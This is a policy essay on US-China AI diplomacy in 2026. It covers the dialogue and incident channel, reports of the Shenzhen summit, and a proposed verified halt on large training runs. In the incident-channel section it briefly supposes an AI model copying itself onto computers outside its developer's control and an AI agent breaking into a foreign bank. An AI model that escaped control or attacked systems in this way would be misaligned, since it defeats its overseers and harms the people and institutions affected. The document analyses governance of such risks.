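Trump was in Beijing from 13 to 15 May. On 19 May the Foreign Ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun said the two presidents had held constructive exchanges on AI and agreed that their governments would hold a dialogue about it, according to gov.cn, the Chinese government's website. Bessent described the coming talks on "AI protocols" as one of the summit's three most important achievements, alongside those on trade and investment. The newsletter aisafetychina noted in *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic* that the two governments had not formally discussed AI risks since the Geneva meeting two years earlier.

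Guo did not say what the dialogue would cover. Bessent said it would aim to stop powerful models from spreading to "non-state actors", such as terrorists and criminals. Before the summit, China's ambassador in Washington, Xie Feng, had suggested more broadly that the two countries join a "race to the top" on safety and "check brakes before setting off".

Bessent's aim of keeping powerful models away from non-state actors would probably require more of China than of the United States. Several leading Chinese companies release open-weight models, while the most capable American models mostly stay on their owners' servers. China would therefore have to restrict its companies' open releases, while American companies would mainly have to guard their models against theft, which they want to do anyway. There is no public sign that Washington has formally asked China for such restrictions. If it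 did, Beijing's answer would be much better evidence of its willingness to accept limits than its signature on another declaration.

Cai Cuihong of Fudan University wrote during the summit that AI security should not be used to justify treating open-source models and scientific exchange as security matters. Cai added that China would not accept "being folded passively" into frameworks defined by the United States alone, but favoured mutual exchange on incident reporting and on methods for evaluating models.

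Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University considered a sweeping agreement "unrealistic" and proposed narrower work, including technical exchanges, joint exercises and a way to communicate about AI incidents. She warned that one country could mistake an AI malfunction for a deliberate attack by the other. An essay from the China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations, one of China's oldest foreign policy think tanks, warned that losing control of AI could cause nuclear, biological and financial security problems.

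These writers do not speak for the Chinese government, but their concern contrasts with the Chinese delegation's reported indifference in Geneva. Better evidence of danger may explain the change. The essay cites the *International AI Safety Report* and an American model, Mythos, as evidence of how fast AI is advancing, which supports this explanation.

Bessent expected the talks to start within four to eight weeks, but they took about eighteen weeks to begin. In July, the Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September* (2026) cited a Reuters report that officials would meet before Xi's visit to Washington. Beijing had not confirmed Bessent's timetable, so the delay is poor evidence against either government.

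### The American proposal in New York

At the Manhattan talks on 20 September, He Lifeng's delegation did not immediately say whether it accepted the American proposal for alerts about AI incidents that threaten national security. Xinhua, China's state news agency, described "candid, in-depth and constructive exchanges" on economic and trade issues, but put AI in the headline of its report, *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026).

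Beijing agreed to an incident channel within a week, while the nuclear pledge took seventeen months from Jake Sullivan's first public proposal. The comparison may overstate Beijing's speed, because officials had been planning the September talks since at least July and may have discussed the channel before Bessent presented it. Xi was also about to make a state visit, and both governments wanted something to announce at the end of it.

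China gave up little by accepting the channel, so its acceptance is weak evidence that it was ready for real limits on AI. Suppose that a Chinese government ready for such limits would accept with probability 0.95, and one that was not ready would accept with probability 0.8. Someone who began with a 0.3 chance that Beijing was ready should then raise that estimate to only about 0.34. Washington deserves similarly modest credit for proposing the channel, since it too would give up very little.

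### Two accounts of one agreement

The White House published its account late on Friday 25 September, and China published its own the next day. Shortly before, it had looked as if there would be nothing to publish. Kelly, Mishra and Murphy wrote in *Before the first AI crisis, Washington and Beijing need a habit* (2026) that the summit had ended without a formal AI agreement, though American officials had announced plans for an incident line before it. All three work with the Institute for Security and Technology, an American non-profit.

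The table compares the two passages on AI. The American wording comes from the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) on Xi's state visit, and the Chinese wording from Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026).

| | White House | Chinese government |
|---|---|---|
| Name | "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" | "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" |
| Status | The two countries "established" it | The two sides "agree on the establishment" of it |
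| Purpose | To "exchange views on risks and benefits related to SI" | To "exchange views on risks and benefits related to AI" |
| Next exchange | "by November 2026" | "in November 2026" |
| Channel | "a bilateral communication channel for SI incidents" | "a bilateral communication channel for AI incidents" |
| What to call the technology | Both leaders agreed on "super intelligence" | No mention |

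The lines on the purpose and the channel match word for word apart from the name of the technology, so officials almost certainly drafted them together. The other differences are small. An October meeting would have met the American deadline but not the Chinese one. Both texts refer to the "next" exchange, which suggests the two governments counted the New York talks as the first.

The agreement requires very little of either government. Officials can exchange views without comparing test results or changing anything a laboratory does, and agreeing to set up a channel does not commit them to using it. AI is seventh of the eight items in the Chinese list.

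*China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report published by ABC News, found no major breakthroughs in the summit but quoted analysts who thought the small steps mattered. One of them, Wang Zichen of the Center for China and Globalization in Beijing, thought the emphasis on working-level contacts and crisis management suggested an effort to make stability "more durable and institutionalized". The two governments also agreed that their militaries would sign a memorandum on crisis communication.

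### What "super intelligence" means here

Trump came up with the new name after complaining on social media about the word "AI", according to *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026). On 29 September he signed an executive order replacing the term "artificial intelligence". Another White House *Fact Sheet* (2026) presented the order as the start of an "era of super intelligence". The White House said Xi had agreed to the change, but official Chinese texts in English still used "AI" in October and November.

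The two governments agreed to discuss AI in general, so officials could spend a whole session on fraud or faulty medical software and still keep their promise. Someone who read only the American name could easily conclude that they had agreed to discuss superintelligence in the usual sense, AI that far surpasses people.

The new usage also makes treaties harder to draft, because a ban on superintelligence in the US government's sense would apply to every chatbot, whereas in the older sense it would apply to systems that nobody is known to have built.

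### Where each government wants the dialogue to lead

Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, wrote after the September summit that the United States was committed to diplomacy on super intelligence, but that dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance". He also rejected any "globalist scheme of control" (Stan, 2026, *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*). The United States will host the G20 summit in Miami in December, and has asked that group not to govern AI either.

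Beijing wants the talks to go further, at least in public. On 29 September the state news agency Xinhua reported that China was willing to keep up the exchanges (*China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue* (2026)). On 23 October the foreign minister, Wang Yi, said the two countries should "jointly discuss globally applicable rules and standards" (Xinhua's *China's top diplomat calls for China-U.S. joint efforts on AI development, governance* (2026)).

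Wang was speaking to two American visitors, the columnist Thomas Friedman and the Asia Society's board co-chair John Thornton, rather than to Bessent. He did not name a rule that China would accept. "Rules and standards" could mean safety tests that every frontier developer must pass, or technical standards that help Chinese companies sell abroad. An American negotiator could find out which he meant by asking him for a draft.

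Washington is therefore more restrictive than Beijing about what the dialogue may become. But Kratsios's rejection of global governance does not rule out a deal between the two countries. Bessent and He would not need the UN's approval or an international regulator to agree on common tests for American and Chinese models.

### Whether the dialogue met in November

It is unclear whether the promised November exchange took place. On 11 November the Russian state outlet Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026) reported Bessent as saying that the two countries had launched a new dialogue on AI. That could mean officials had met, or only that the dialogue formally existed. Six days later, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) still described the talks as due that month.

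The official Chinese account of the Shenzhen summit on 19 November does not mention any session of the dialogue. Officials can meet without announcing it, so the omission does not show that either government broke its promise. But it means that nobody outside the two governments can yet judge the dialogue by who attended or what they discussed.

### Shenzhen

Trump and Xi met for an hour in Shenzhen on 19 November, during the APEC summit. The mood was friendly, even though new American curbs on renting chips to Chinese companies took effect the same day. Xi had welcomed Trump at the airport, which he had not done for any other foreign leader since taking power in 2012, according to Ng (2026) in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*.

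Trump told the APEC meeting that the United States opposed global regulation that could control or stifle AI, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). The official Chinese account, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), reports that Xi told Trump the two countries should "strengthen communication and coordination" to guard against AI's safety risks and ensure that AI "always remains under human control".

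The two statements conflict less than they seem to. Trump rejected rules for the whole world, while Xi asked for coordination between the United States and China, which Trump had already accepted in September. Xi did not propose a rule or say what would count as human control, so a Chinese leader who intended to race could have said the same thing.

Other accounts of the meeting went further. Bessent told CNBC the next day that the leaders had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026)). According to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026), the leaders also agreed on "minimum guardrails" for AI safety, and Trump said he and Xi had discussed superintelligence without defining it.

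| What was reported | Who said or reported it | In the official Chinese account? |
|---|---|---|
| The two countries should coordinate on AI safety and keep AI under human control | Xi | Yes, as Xi's own words |
| Humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI | Bessent | No |
| The leaders agreed on "minimum guardrails" | BigGo Finance | No |
| The leaders discussed superintelligence but did not define it | Trump, according to BigGo Finance | No |
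| The two governments will draw up an action plan for "strategic stability" | Xinhua | Yes, as an agreement |

The Chinese account separates Xi's remarks from what "the two sides agreed". The only agreement it lists is the action plan, which concerns the relationship as a whole. The sentence on AI is among Xi's remarks, so the account records a proposal from Xi on AI but no answer from Trump.

Bessent may still be right. Governments often leave things out of their summaries, and Xi's phrase about human control could describe the same conversation. But after the Lima meeting in 2024, both governments published similar statements about nuclear weapons, so each could point to what the other had accepted. If an American official later accused China of breaking the Shenzhen understanding, the evidence would be a television interview with Bessent, the American treasury secretary.

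Bessent's version would be a very large commitment if both armed forces took it literally, because a ship's missile defences, for example, may have to react faster than a person can think. A human could be "involved" by approving each shot or only by switching the system on earlier that day. In *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, Udinmwen (2026) describes a narrower understanding, that AI should not launch major military strikes on its own, and notes that neither government has explained how it would work.

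The weaker meaning better fits what both governments did elsewhere. In February, both declined to endorse the A Coruña principles on military AI, which include human responsibility for weapons. Within a day of Bessent's interview, the UN conference on autonomous weapons in Geneva ended without a commitment to binding rules, which American diplomats had resisted.

"Minimum guardrails" is vaguer still. Without a published list of what the guardrails require, the phrase adds nothing to Xi's remark about human control.

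### What the incident channel lacks

Washington and Beijing have not publicly said what an AI incident is. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, found it unclear which incidents would be serious enough for the planned channel and what each side would tell the other. Some people have compared the channel to the "red telephone" of the Cold War, according to Berkowitz, but American and Soviet leaders both knew what a nuclear launch was.

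If an American company discovered that a model it was testing had copied itself onto computers outside the company's control, engineers would probably call this serious even if the model had done no damage. The September agreement does not make clear whether Washington should tell Beijing at once, only if some of the computers are in China, or not at all.

A government also has to want to send the warning. Suppose it loses 3 units by admitting an incident, through embarrassment and clues about what its laboratories can do. If it stays silent and the other side discovers the incident and mistakes it for an attack, it loses 10. Sending the warning is then better only when the chance of discovery is above 30 percent (3 divided by 10).

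On these invented figures, the channel would mostly carry news likely to come out anyway, such as an AI agent breaking into a foreign bank. A near-disaster inside a lab would probably stay secret, although engineers in the other country might learn more from it. A formal duty to report would help only if each side had some chance of catching the other hiding an incident.

Bessent has said that either side should be able to warn the other promptly about serious incidents involving its own models. But EconoTimes reported in November that officials had not said publicly who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert. If the first person to read a warning is a trade official who has to find a specialist and an interpreter, a fast-moving AI agent could do a great deal of damage before anyone replies.

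The rules for what happens after an alert also affect whether the other side will believe it. A country that attacked deliberately would have good reason to call the attack an accident. Suppose the receiving government thinks an accident and an attack are equally likely, and expects a sender to claim an accident 90 percent of the time after a real accident and 60 percent of the time after an attack. The claim would then raise the government's estimate of the chance of an accident from 50 percent to only 60 percent.

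Technical help would be far more persuasive evidence of an accident. Suppose there is a 60 percent chance that a government would hand over the details needed to shut the system down after an accident, but only a 5 percent chance after an attack. Receiving those details would raise the estimated probability that the incident was an accident from 50 to about 92 percent. The published agreement does not oblige a government to provide them.

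The two governments may have settled some of these questions privately, and they would have a reason to keep secret how serious an incident must be to require an alert. If that threshold were public, a government could stay just below it and say it had nothing to report. But officials who might send or receive an alert would still need instructions.

Kelly and colleagues recommend "a habit of talking" in the title of their article, and officials who already know each other could judge a warning faster. But such habits have been hard to keep, and China has suspended other talks because of disputes over Taiwan. If either government can close the AI channel during a dispute, the channel may be unavailable in the kind of crisis where a malfunction could look like an attack. The leaders' friendship is not much of a safeguard either, since neither will be in power forever. In Shenzhen, Trump told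 Xi that they would never have a problem as long as the two of them were in charge.

### The people who know and the people who can decide

Economic policy officials negotiated the channel. Bessent runs the US Treasury and He Lifeng oversees trade and finance, so both have enough authority to commit their governments but would need help to define an AI incident. According to the Asia Society's roadmap, the people with AI expertise in both governments lack authority.

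The National Security Agency's specialists might be the first in the US government to recognise a serious incident, but the cyber test they rely on is classified. Shanghai AI Lab has expertise in extreme risks, but a research laboratory cannot make promises for the Chinese state.

This division of labour may have helped in September, because senior officials could agree quickly on a text that avoided technical questions. It will probably slow the next stage, when specialists will need their superiors' permission to agree on any threshold or share any information.

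Matt Sheehan's "AI safety in parallel" would need less of that authority. Under this approach, the two countries share methods, but each decides what to do about its own models. The specialists would need permission to share a method but not the power to bind their countries, and there would be no commitments to verify. The September text allows this, since explaining how to test for a risk is one way to exchange views on it.

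That independence also limits what the approach can achieve. If American or Chinese testers found a dangerous ability in a model and the company released it anyway, the other country could not accuse their government of breaking a promise. Parallel work suits dangers that each government already wants to reduce, such as terrorists obtaining a pathogen. It does much less to ease the fear that a careful laboratory will lose to a careless one.

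For the dialogue to work the way Sheehan describes, Bessent and He would have to bring in people whose job is testing AI models and let them speak fairly freely. One of the most useful things to learn about a November session would therefore be whether such people took part.

### Who was the obstacle in 2026?

By September 2026, Washington had proposed a communication channel and Beijing had accepted it, so Washington was not the obstacle on that issue. Earlier events give the argument more support. From January 2025, the new administration showed little interest in continuing Biden's dialogue. When it began asking for talks again in 2026, the two governments reached an agreement within months. China had agreed to a second round of talks in August 2024, so the American position had changed more. This suggests that Washington had been the main obstacle to a channel for more than a year.

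The inference is not conclusive, because the technology changed over the same period. Chinese experts cited new American models as a reason to talk, so Beijing may also have become more eager. The first session came eighteen weeks after the May summit, and it is unclear which government was responsible for the wait.

Washington remains the clearer obstacle to global declarations and standards. Trump and Kratsios both rejected global governance in the autumn of 2026, while Wang called for global rules. But Wang gives up nothing by doing so until somebody proposes a rule that Chinese companies would dislike. By November, neither government was refusing to make bilateral statements, although their accounts of what they had agreed in Shenzhen differed.

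There is less evidence on shared safety practice. The dialogue could produce common tests or an exchange of methods, but neither government has published an offer. If Washington pressed for Bessent's original aim of keeping powerful models from non-state actors, Beijing might well resist, because China would have to restrict its open models. Bessent would be an awkward negotiator if Beijing pressed for jointly written standards, because he wrote in the spring that the real threat was letting any other country set the global standard.

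Neither government is known to have proposed verified limits at any of the three summits, and both had dismissed calls for a slowdown shortly before Xi arrived in Washington. The talks therefore give advocates who blame Washington and hawks who blame Beijing almost no reason to change their minds about limits. China accepted Bessent's request for a warning system, but that is very little evidence of how it would respond to a request to stop training larger models.

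## Proposals for a binding halt and whether China has been asked

A dialogue and an incident channel require little of either government. The most demanding proposals would stop the development of more capable AI until researchers know how to control it. The most detailed of these is a draft treaty that the non-profit MIRI published in November 2025. Both countries would give up a great deal by signing it, so Beijing's answer to such an offer would be far better evidence of its willingness to accept binding limits than its signatures on declarations. Neither government has publicly proposed such a halt to the other.

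### What the draft agreement would restrict

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a halt that could last for decades. The halt would limit how much computation is used to train a model and restrict research that makes training more efficient. The paper measures computation in floating-point operations (FLOP), the individual calculations that chips perform.

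| Size of the training run | Rule under the draft |
|---|---|
| Below 10²² FLOP | No approval needed |
| 10²² to 10²⁴ FLOP | American and Chinese inspectors at the site must both approve it in writing |
| Above 10²⁴ FLOP | Banned |
| More than 10²³ FLOP of further training on a model that predates the agreement | Banned |

These limits are low. The Chinese model DeepSeek-V3 took about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train, three times the proposed maximum, and by mid-2025 companies had already trained between 50 and 100 models above that maximum. Companies could keep running those models. Scher and colleagues would rather limit what a model can do, but nobody can reliably predict that before the model is trained.

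A cap on computation would not work for long by itself, because better methods have been cutting the computation needed for a given level of ability to about a third of the previous year's amount. At that rate, a laboratory could match DeepSeek-V3 without exceeding the cap after one year. The draft also restricts research into better training methods for general-purpose AI, more efficient AI chips, and ways of spreading training across many small sites. Work on specific uses such as medical diagnosis could continue. Scher and colleagues concede that restricting research is normally a bad idea, but they see no other way to make a halt last.

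### How inspectors would check

Within 120 days, each country would have to move any cluster of AI chips more powerful than sixteen of Nvidia's H100s into declared facilities that inspectors could visit. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. They would need about a week to reach 10²² FLOP and two years to reach 10²⁴, so a small hidden cluster would be a slow way to break the ban. Inspectors would also track new chips from the factory to the data centre.

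Inspectors would then have to check what the chips were doing. Their methods would include using cameras, measuring power use, and rerunning work that the operator had declared. Training currently needs much faster connections between chips than running a finished model does, so slow cables could prevent training while still allowing finished models to run. If inspectors could not be confident about a site, its operator would have to switch the chips off.

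Research is harder to monitor because there may be nothing to count. The draft suggests interviewing researchers, protecting whistleblowers and placing auditors inside high-risk organisations. Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading AI companies employ only about 5,000 technical researchers, which makes monitoring more feasible. But they accept that a few people working on a new approach with ordinary computers could be hard to find.

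McBride and Thierer argue that effective monitoring would require deep access to models, data and code, which governments and companies are very unlikely to grant. The draft does require such access, since a laboratory planning a training run of between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP would have to submit all its training code and data for review. The two sides therefore roughly agree on how intrusive the checks would have to be, but disagree on whether governments and companies would accept them.

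### What each government would give up

Scher and colleagues acknowledge that their agreement "cedes the U.S. technological lead in AI". American companies could keep running their existing models, but they could not extend their lead by training larger ones. China would give up the chance to overtake them. Both governments would risk exposing commercial and military secrets and would impose large costs on their own industries.

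They would also have to make their chips easier to attack, because the draft concentrates chips partly so that other countries could disable them if a government broke the agreement. The Pentagon and the People's Liberation Army would surely both object. Sensitive military data centres could have lighter inspections but would not be exempt.

China would get two things it has long wanted. The United States and China would start as the only members of the council that runs the agreement, each with a veto. Sales of AI chips between members would normally be approved, so Washington would have to abandon most of its present chip controls while China remained a member. Sales of chip-making equipment would need the council's consent, so Washington could still block them.

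These terms partly address Salib's objection that China will not accept permanent second place, because new models in both countries would face the same limit. But American companies would start with better models and far more chips to run them on, so Beijing could still see the agreement as a way to preserve an American advantage.

Scher and colleagues write that "there does not yet exist the political will" for their agreement. They thought that in mid-2025 neither government was worried enough about superintelligence to halt development. They suggest starting with measures to build confidence and transparency, then adding limits as political support grows.

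### Whether anyone has made an offer

By early December 2026 there was no public record of either government offering the other a halt, or even a verified cap on training. A secret offer is possible, but American officials have not spoken as if they had made one. On 8 September Bessent said, "We can't pause. You can't, because the Chinese won't pause," according to the Center for American Progress. He was predicting what China would do, and did not mention any proposal that it had turned down.

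The two known requests from that month were much smaller, and neither would have required laboratories to limit the size of their models. Washington had suggested asking laboratories in both countries to "police themselves" and share information to prevent cyberattacks. American officials also wanted a working group of technical experts with the authority to negotiate, according to *Deep mutual distrust will scupper US-China co-operation on AI* (2026).

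The most prominent requests for a slowdown came from company executives, who cannot commit the US government to anything. Sam Altman of OpenAI said that a deal between Trump and Xi would be "like a one-page document". That is optimistic, since the definitions alone take up several pages of MIRI's draft. On 12 September, Amodei argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that companies had to improve their models more slowly. According to *Trump and Xi not likely to agree to AI slowdown at meeting*, he wanted the US and China to agree on a "speed limit", or at least promise not to use AI to develop biological weapons.

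*Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* (Stan, 2026) reported that China's commerce ministry criticised the plan within two days. But Amodei's essay also asked Washington to stop selling China powerful chips and chip-making equipment, and to restrict its access to data centres abroad. Even a Chinese government that wanted equal limits would have had good reason to reject that package, because it would have slowed China more than the United States. In The News International's *Does China agrees with US AI safety fears?* (2026), Lian Jye Su of the research firm Omdia said that China was "definitely not receptive" to a pause shaped by American companies, which likewise leaves open how it would respond to a pause on equal terms.

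### What people who dealt with Beijing remember

Julian Gewirtz, a former senior director for China on Biden's National Security Council, gives the best firsthand account of an earlier approach to Beijing. He said in ChinaTalk's *Xi-Trump to talk AI Safety, Huh?* in May 2026 that Biden's officials had pushed hard to put AI safety on the two presidents' agenda. Beijing first gave them "the cold shoulder", partly because it was unhappy about export controls. It became willing to discuss the subject after realising that other countries expected the two powers to lead and that talking had little downside.

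Gewirtz's account supports the hawks' view that China makes agreements when they require little of it. But he also says a dialogue became impossible in early 2025 because the United States "didn't even want it".

Mark Beall, an American who met Communist Party advisers and the directors of AI laboratories in Beijing, described a more discouraging exchange in May 2026. When he pointed out to a Chinese counterpart that Washington and Moscow took more than a decade after the Cuban missile crisis to build up nuclear coordination, the counterpart replied, "That did not end well for the Soviet Union," according to Townhall's *Trump Has the Cards for an AI Deal With China*. The remark came from one unnamed person, but it fits McGuire's account of Chinese strategists who see arms control as a trap for the weaker power.

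Matt Sheehan found less settled opinions in September 2025, when he asked people involved in a Chinese framework on AI risk about its new safety passages. He told ChinaTalk they had said that the subject was on the agenda but that they did not yet know what they thought about it.

None of these people describes Beijing's answer to a proposed limit on AI development, because none of them says that anyone proposed one.

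China does not appear to have made an offer either. The closest thing to one is a post by the state broadcaster CCTV shortly before the September talks, which many observers took as a signal of Beijing's conditions. As the Center for American Progress describes it, the post raised "joint testing and possible regulation" of capabilities that could cause serious harm. Its conditions were that the United States separate real security threats from ordinary competition and show that any rules worked equally well against its own companies. No American negotiator seems to have publicly asked which capabilities Beijing would test or what would happen to a model that failed.

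Beijing sounded more worried by November. An article in *Qiushi*, the Communist Party's theory journal, warned that AI could develop goals at odds with human expectations and threaten human survival. But *Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026) points out that the article did not call for a slowdown.

### The hawks' reply

Hawks can accept all of this and still think a halt is hopeless. They argue that China has signed only texts that required no sacrifice. Nobody has asked it to give up anything significant, so advocates cannot point to an example of Chinese restraint. An American president who agreed to a halt would therefore be risking the country's lead on the basis of speeches.

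Chinese companies keep releasing strong models. Stanford University's AI Index found that the best American model was only 2.7 percent ahead of the best Chinese one in March 2026, according to Euronews' *As the West mulls slowing AI down will China follow suit* (2026). The article says countries do not typically agree to slow down when the gap is this small. Moonshot AI released its Kimi K3 model in July, and Zhipu wants its next model to be "fully self-training", according to jacquesthibs. Such a model would be close to the kind of development that MIRI most wants to prevent.

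McBride and Thierer add that governments break their legal commitments when their security or prosperity is at stake. Amodei told ChinaTalk in early 2025 that he worried both countries might keep pushing forward if they were equally matched. Sheehan, who is not a hawk, also had "very low expectations" in May 2026 for a bargain in which each country holds back because the other does.

China's new models are weaker evidence against its interest in a mutual halt than they seem. American laboratories were also releasing stronger models in 2026, and a Chinese government that wanted a halt would have no more reason than Washington to stop first. The Chinese releases do show that China would give up something valuable. The shrinking gap between the two countries could make a deal easier, since a freeze would not leave China far behind, but it also gives Beijing more hope of winning.

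The hawks' best evidence is Beijing's long resistance to nuclear arms control and its slow response to Biden's officials. Neither involved limits on AI development, but both suggest that China is more likely to refuse a binding halt than its speeches imply.

### The advocates' rejoinder

Advocates answer that the failure to ask China for any major concession reflects as badly on Washington as on Beijing. Only an offer could show whether China would accept, and Washington has not made one. The Center for American Progress wanted American officials to "outright ask" China in September whether it was open to ways of pacing development. Scott Alexander, in Astral Codex Ten, agrees that China might say no but thinks "we should get the offer out there". A framework drafted now might also be useful later if an accident frightened both governments into wanting one.

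This is a good reply to anyone who says that China has rejected a halt, but it is not evidence that China would accept one. Alvin Wang Graylin calls the belief that China would keep going if America slowed down "complete BS" in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The Myth of the AI Race, With Alvin Wang Graylin*. Bessent says just as confidently that "the Chinese won't pause". No Chinese refusal or acceptance supports either claim.

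China's willingness to agree to a halt is untested, but that does not make the odds even. A hawk who puts the chance of agreement at 5 percent and an advocate who puts it at 30 percent can both defend their figures from the record so far, though neither can defend certainty. Advocates should also admit that Beijing has been free to propose a halt itself. Washington has publicly dismissed a slowdown, but it has never had to answer a written Chinese proposal.

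### Whether anyone wants the United States to stop alone

Almost all pause proposals are for a mutual pause. Alexander supports the point in Astral Codex Ten by quoting Eliezer Yudkowsky, the best-known proponent of a halt, whose book says the goal is not for one country to stop and fall behind. David Krueger, who spoke at recent protests for a pause, sets out a sequence in which company leaders agree to a conditional pause first, followed by the United States and China, and then other countries.

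An analysis from Fudan University in Shanghai stresses that Anthropic's version of a pause would need both the United States and China to take part.

Bessent's remark about the Chinese is therefore a strong objection to stopping alone, but it gives little reason not to offer a deal. The Center for American Progress notes that his reasoning could even favour a deal, since Chinese cooperation would remove the obstacle he named, though his position might not change.

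The better objections Alexander lists are that China might not agree, that it might agree and cheat, and that a pause could delay large benefits from AI. He replies that both countries could keep using their current models and could agree in advance on what would start and end the pause. Whether those answers hold up depends on whether compliance can be verified and how dangerous further progress is, which are the main points of disagreement.

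Krueger says he focuses on America because "China has shown more interest in slowing down and regulating". That may be true of China's domestic regulation, but the evidence for its interest in a halt consists of signals that require Beijing to give up very little.

### A treaty or disruption

Some China hawks are also starting to consider a treaty, for competitive reasons. In July 2026 Robert Wright reported in NonZero's *The coming US-China rapprochement* that Jeremie Harris, an AI policy analyst known as a China hawk, had said a treaty with China would "have to be on the table". Harris thinks the US government was right in principle to hold back two powerful American models while it assessed them, but that doing so routinely would slow American companies and give China a chance to exploit the delay.

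Harris sees two ways to prevent this. Washington can reach an enforceable and verifiable treaty with China, or it can "degrade, deter, disrupt" China's ability to build AI. He calls the second option "sub-threshold warfare", meaning hostile acts that stop short of open war. He thinks verifying a treaty would be "very hard".

The choice is probably less stark than that, because Washington could also strengthen its defences, exchange safety methods with China or accept more risk. The two options also overlap, since MIRI's draft allows members to disrupt a project that breaks the rules. But Harris shows that a hawk can favour a treaty without trusting Beijing, if the alternative is dangerous enough.

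His argument also makes an offer harder to design. If Washington will sabotage Chinese data centres after a refusal, the offer is an ultimatum. Beijing might then accept without meaning to comply, or refuse because it will not negotiate under threat. Either response would be hard to interpret, and a refusal could do great damage.

Wright wants a treaty because he thinks dangers from AI cross borders too easily for national policy to contain them. He doubts that narrow deals between hostile governments will be enough, so he also wants deeper economic and scientific ties, which would let each country learn more about the other informally. Hawks who care about safety prefer the Cold War model, in which Washington and Moscow limited weapons while remaining enemies. A first agreement would have to follow the Cold War model, because the ties Wright wants would take years to build.

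### Whether either government would keep its word

China might break an agreement even if Xi intended to keep it, because local officials have often protected valuable industries from national rules. During the anti-pollution campaign that began in 2013, some under-reported emissions until Beijing sent its own inspectors. A province with a prized AI laboratory might do the same, and Chinese regulators would struggle to stop it, since they have little independence. Foreign inspectors could help the central government as well as Washington, though Beijing would find that hard to admit.

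Chinese officials also have reasons to doubt American commitments. The United States left the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty in 2002 and the nuclear agreement with Iran in 2018, both after a change of president. A promise from Trump might not bind the next administration, and even a treaty approved by the Senate might not prevent withdrawal.

Inspections deal with secret cheating better than with open withdrawal. A government that withdrew from MIRI's agreement would still have its chips and could restart large training runs quickly. Scher and colleagues recognise this danger and note that destroying the chips would give other countries much more time to react, but they chose to keep the chips so that people could go on using existing AI. Their agreement therefore relies on sanctions, and ultimately on the threat of disruption, to stop a government from leaving.

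### When an offer is worth making

Uncertainty about Beijing is a reason to make an offer only if a failed offer would do Washington little harm. Suppose a working agreement would be worth 100 to Washington. Under a conditional offer, nothing takes effect until both countries pass an inspection, so Washington would lose 1 if Beijing refused and 10 if Beijing later cheated. If Washington instead stopped first to show good faith, it would lose 10 if Beijing refused and 40 if Beijing cheated. The table uses these invented figures to compare a hawk and an advocate.

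| | Beijing complies | Beijing accepts but cheats | Beijing refuses | Value of a conditional offer | Value of stopping first |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hawk's estimate | 5% | 10% | 85% | +3 | −7.5 |
| Advocate's estimate | 30% | 10% | 60% | +28 | +20 |

The hawk should make the conditional offer despite expecting it to fail, but should not stop first. Even the conditional offer is not worthwhile for the hawk if the loss from a refusal exceeds about 4.7.

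A refusal could do that much harm if Washington suspended its chip controls during long negotiations, or if Beijing used the talks to put off other measures. It would do much less harm if American laboratories kept working and the talks had a fixed end date. Someone who thinks American leadership is safer than any halt would reject the figure of 100. McBride and Thierer seem close to that view, so China's acceptance might not change their minds.

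### What a serious test would look like

MIRI's full agreement would be a poor first request because Beijing could object to the research ban, the inspections or the whole idea of superintelligence, and Washington would not know which objection mattered. A smaller offer could include a few of the agreement's provisions.

The two governments could agree that for six months neither would allow a training run larger than the largest one either country had completed. A single ceiling would avoid the complaint that each country was being frozen in its current place. It would probably restrict China little at first, because Chinese companies have fewer chips, so the real test for Beijing would be whether it accepted inspections. Each government would list its data centres with more computing power than 10,000 H100s, and the other's inspectors would visit two of their choice. Scher and colleagues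 think intelligence services could probably locate sites of that size, so a government that left one off the list would risk being caught.

Beijing would have 120 days to answer. Washington should deliver the offer privately, so that Xi could accept without appearing to give in, then publish it after the deadline so that others could judge the result. It should avoid new chip restrictions in the meantime. Applying the same rules to American laboratories would meet one of the conditions in the CCTV post.

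American officials would need to decide beforehand how to interpret each possible answer. Otherwise hawks could treat any delay as a refusal, and advocates of a halt could explain away an actual refusal.

| Beijing's response | What Washington should conclude |
|---|---|
| It accepts and admits the inspectors | Beijing is much more likely to be ready for limits, and a longer agreement is worth negotiating |
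| It proposes different terms, such as fewer visits or access to chips | There is no verdict yet, and one extension of 60 days is reasonable |
| It accepts but keeps the inspectors out | Beijing wants the credit without the scrutiny, and the ceiling should lapse |
| It refuses or does not answer | Beijing is probably not ready for verified limits, and advocates should stop citing its openness as evidence that it is |

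How much a refusal revealed would depend on the quality of the offer. In the Paris example, refusing a demanding but fair request lowered the estimated probability that Beijing was ready for restraint from 0.30 to 0.16. Suppose Washington attached new chip restrictions, so that even a government ready for restraint would accept only 20 percent of the time, and one that was not ready would accept 5 percent of the time. A refusal would then lower the estimate only to about 0.27, so hawks would learn very little from it.

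A refusal should not automatically lead to sabotage or an end to all contact. The dialogue and the incident channel would still be useful, and Washington could ask again if the evidence of danger grew stronger or the leaders changed.

Washington would also have to let Chinese inspectors into two American data centres chosen by Beijing. If Trump or the companies that own the centres refused, Washington could not make the offer, and whether China would accept it would remain unknown.
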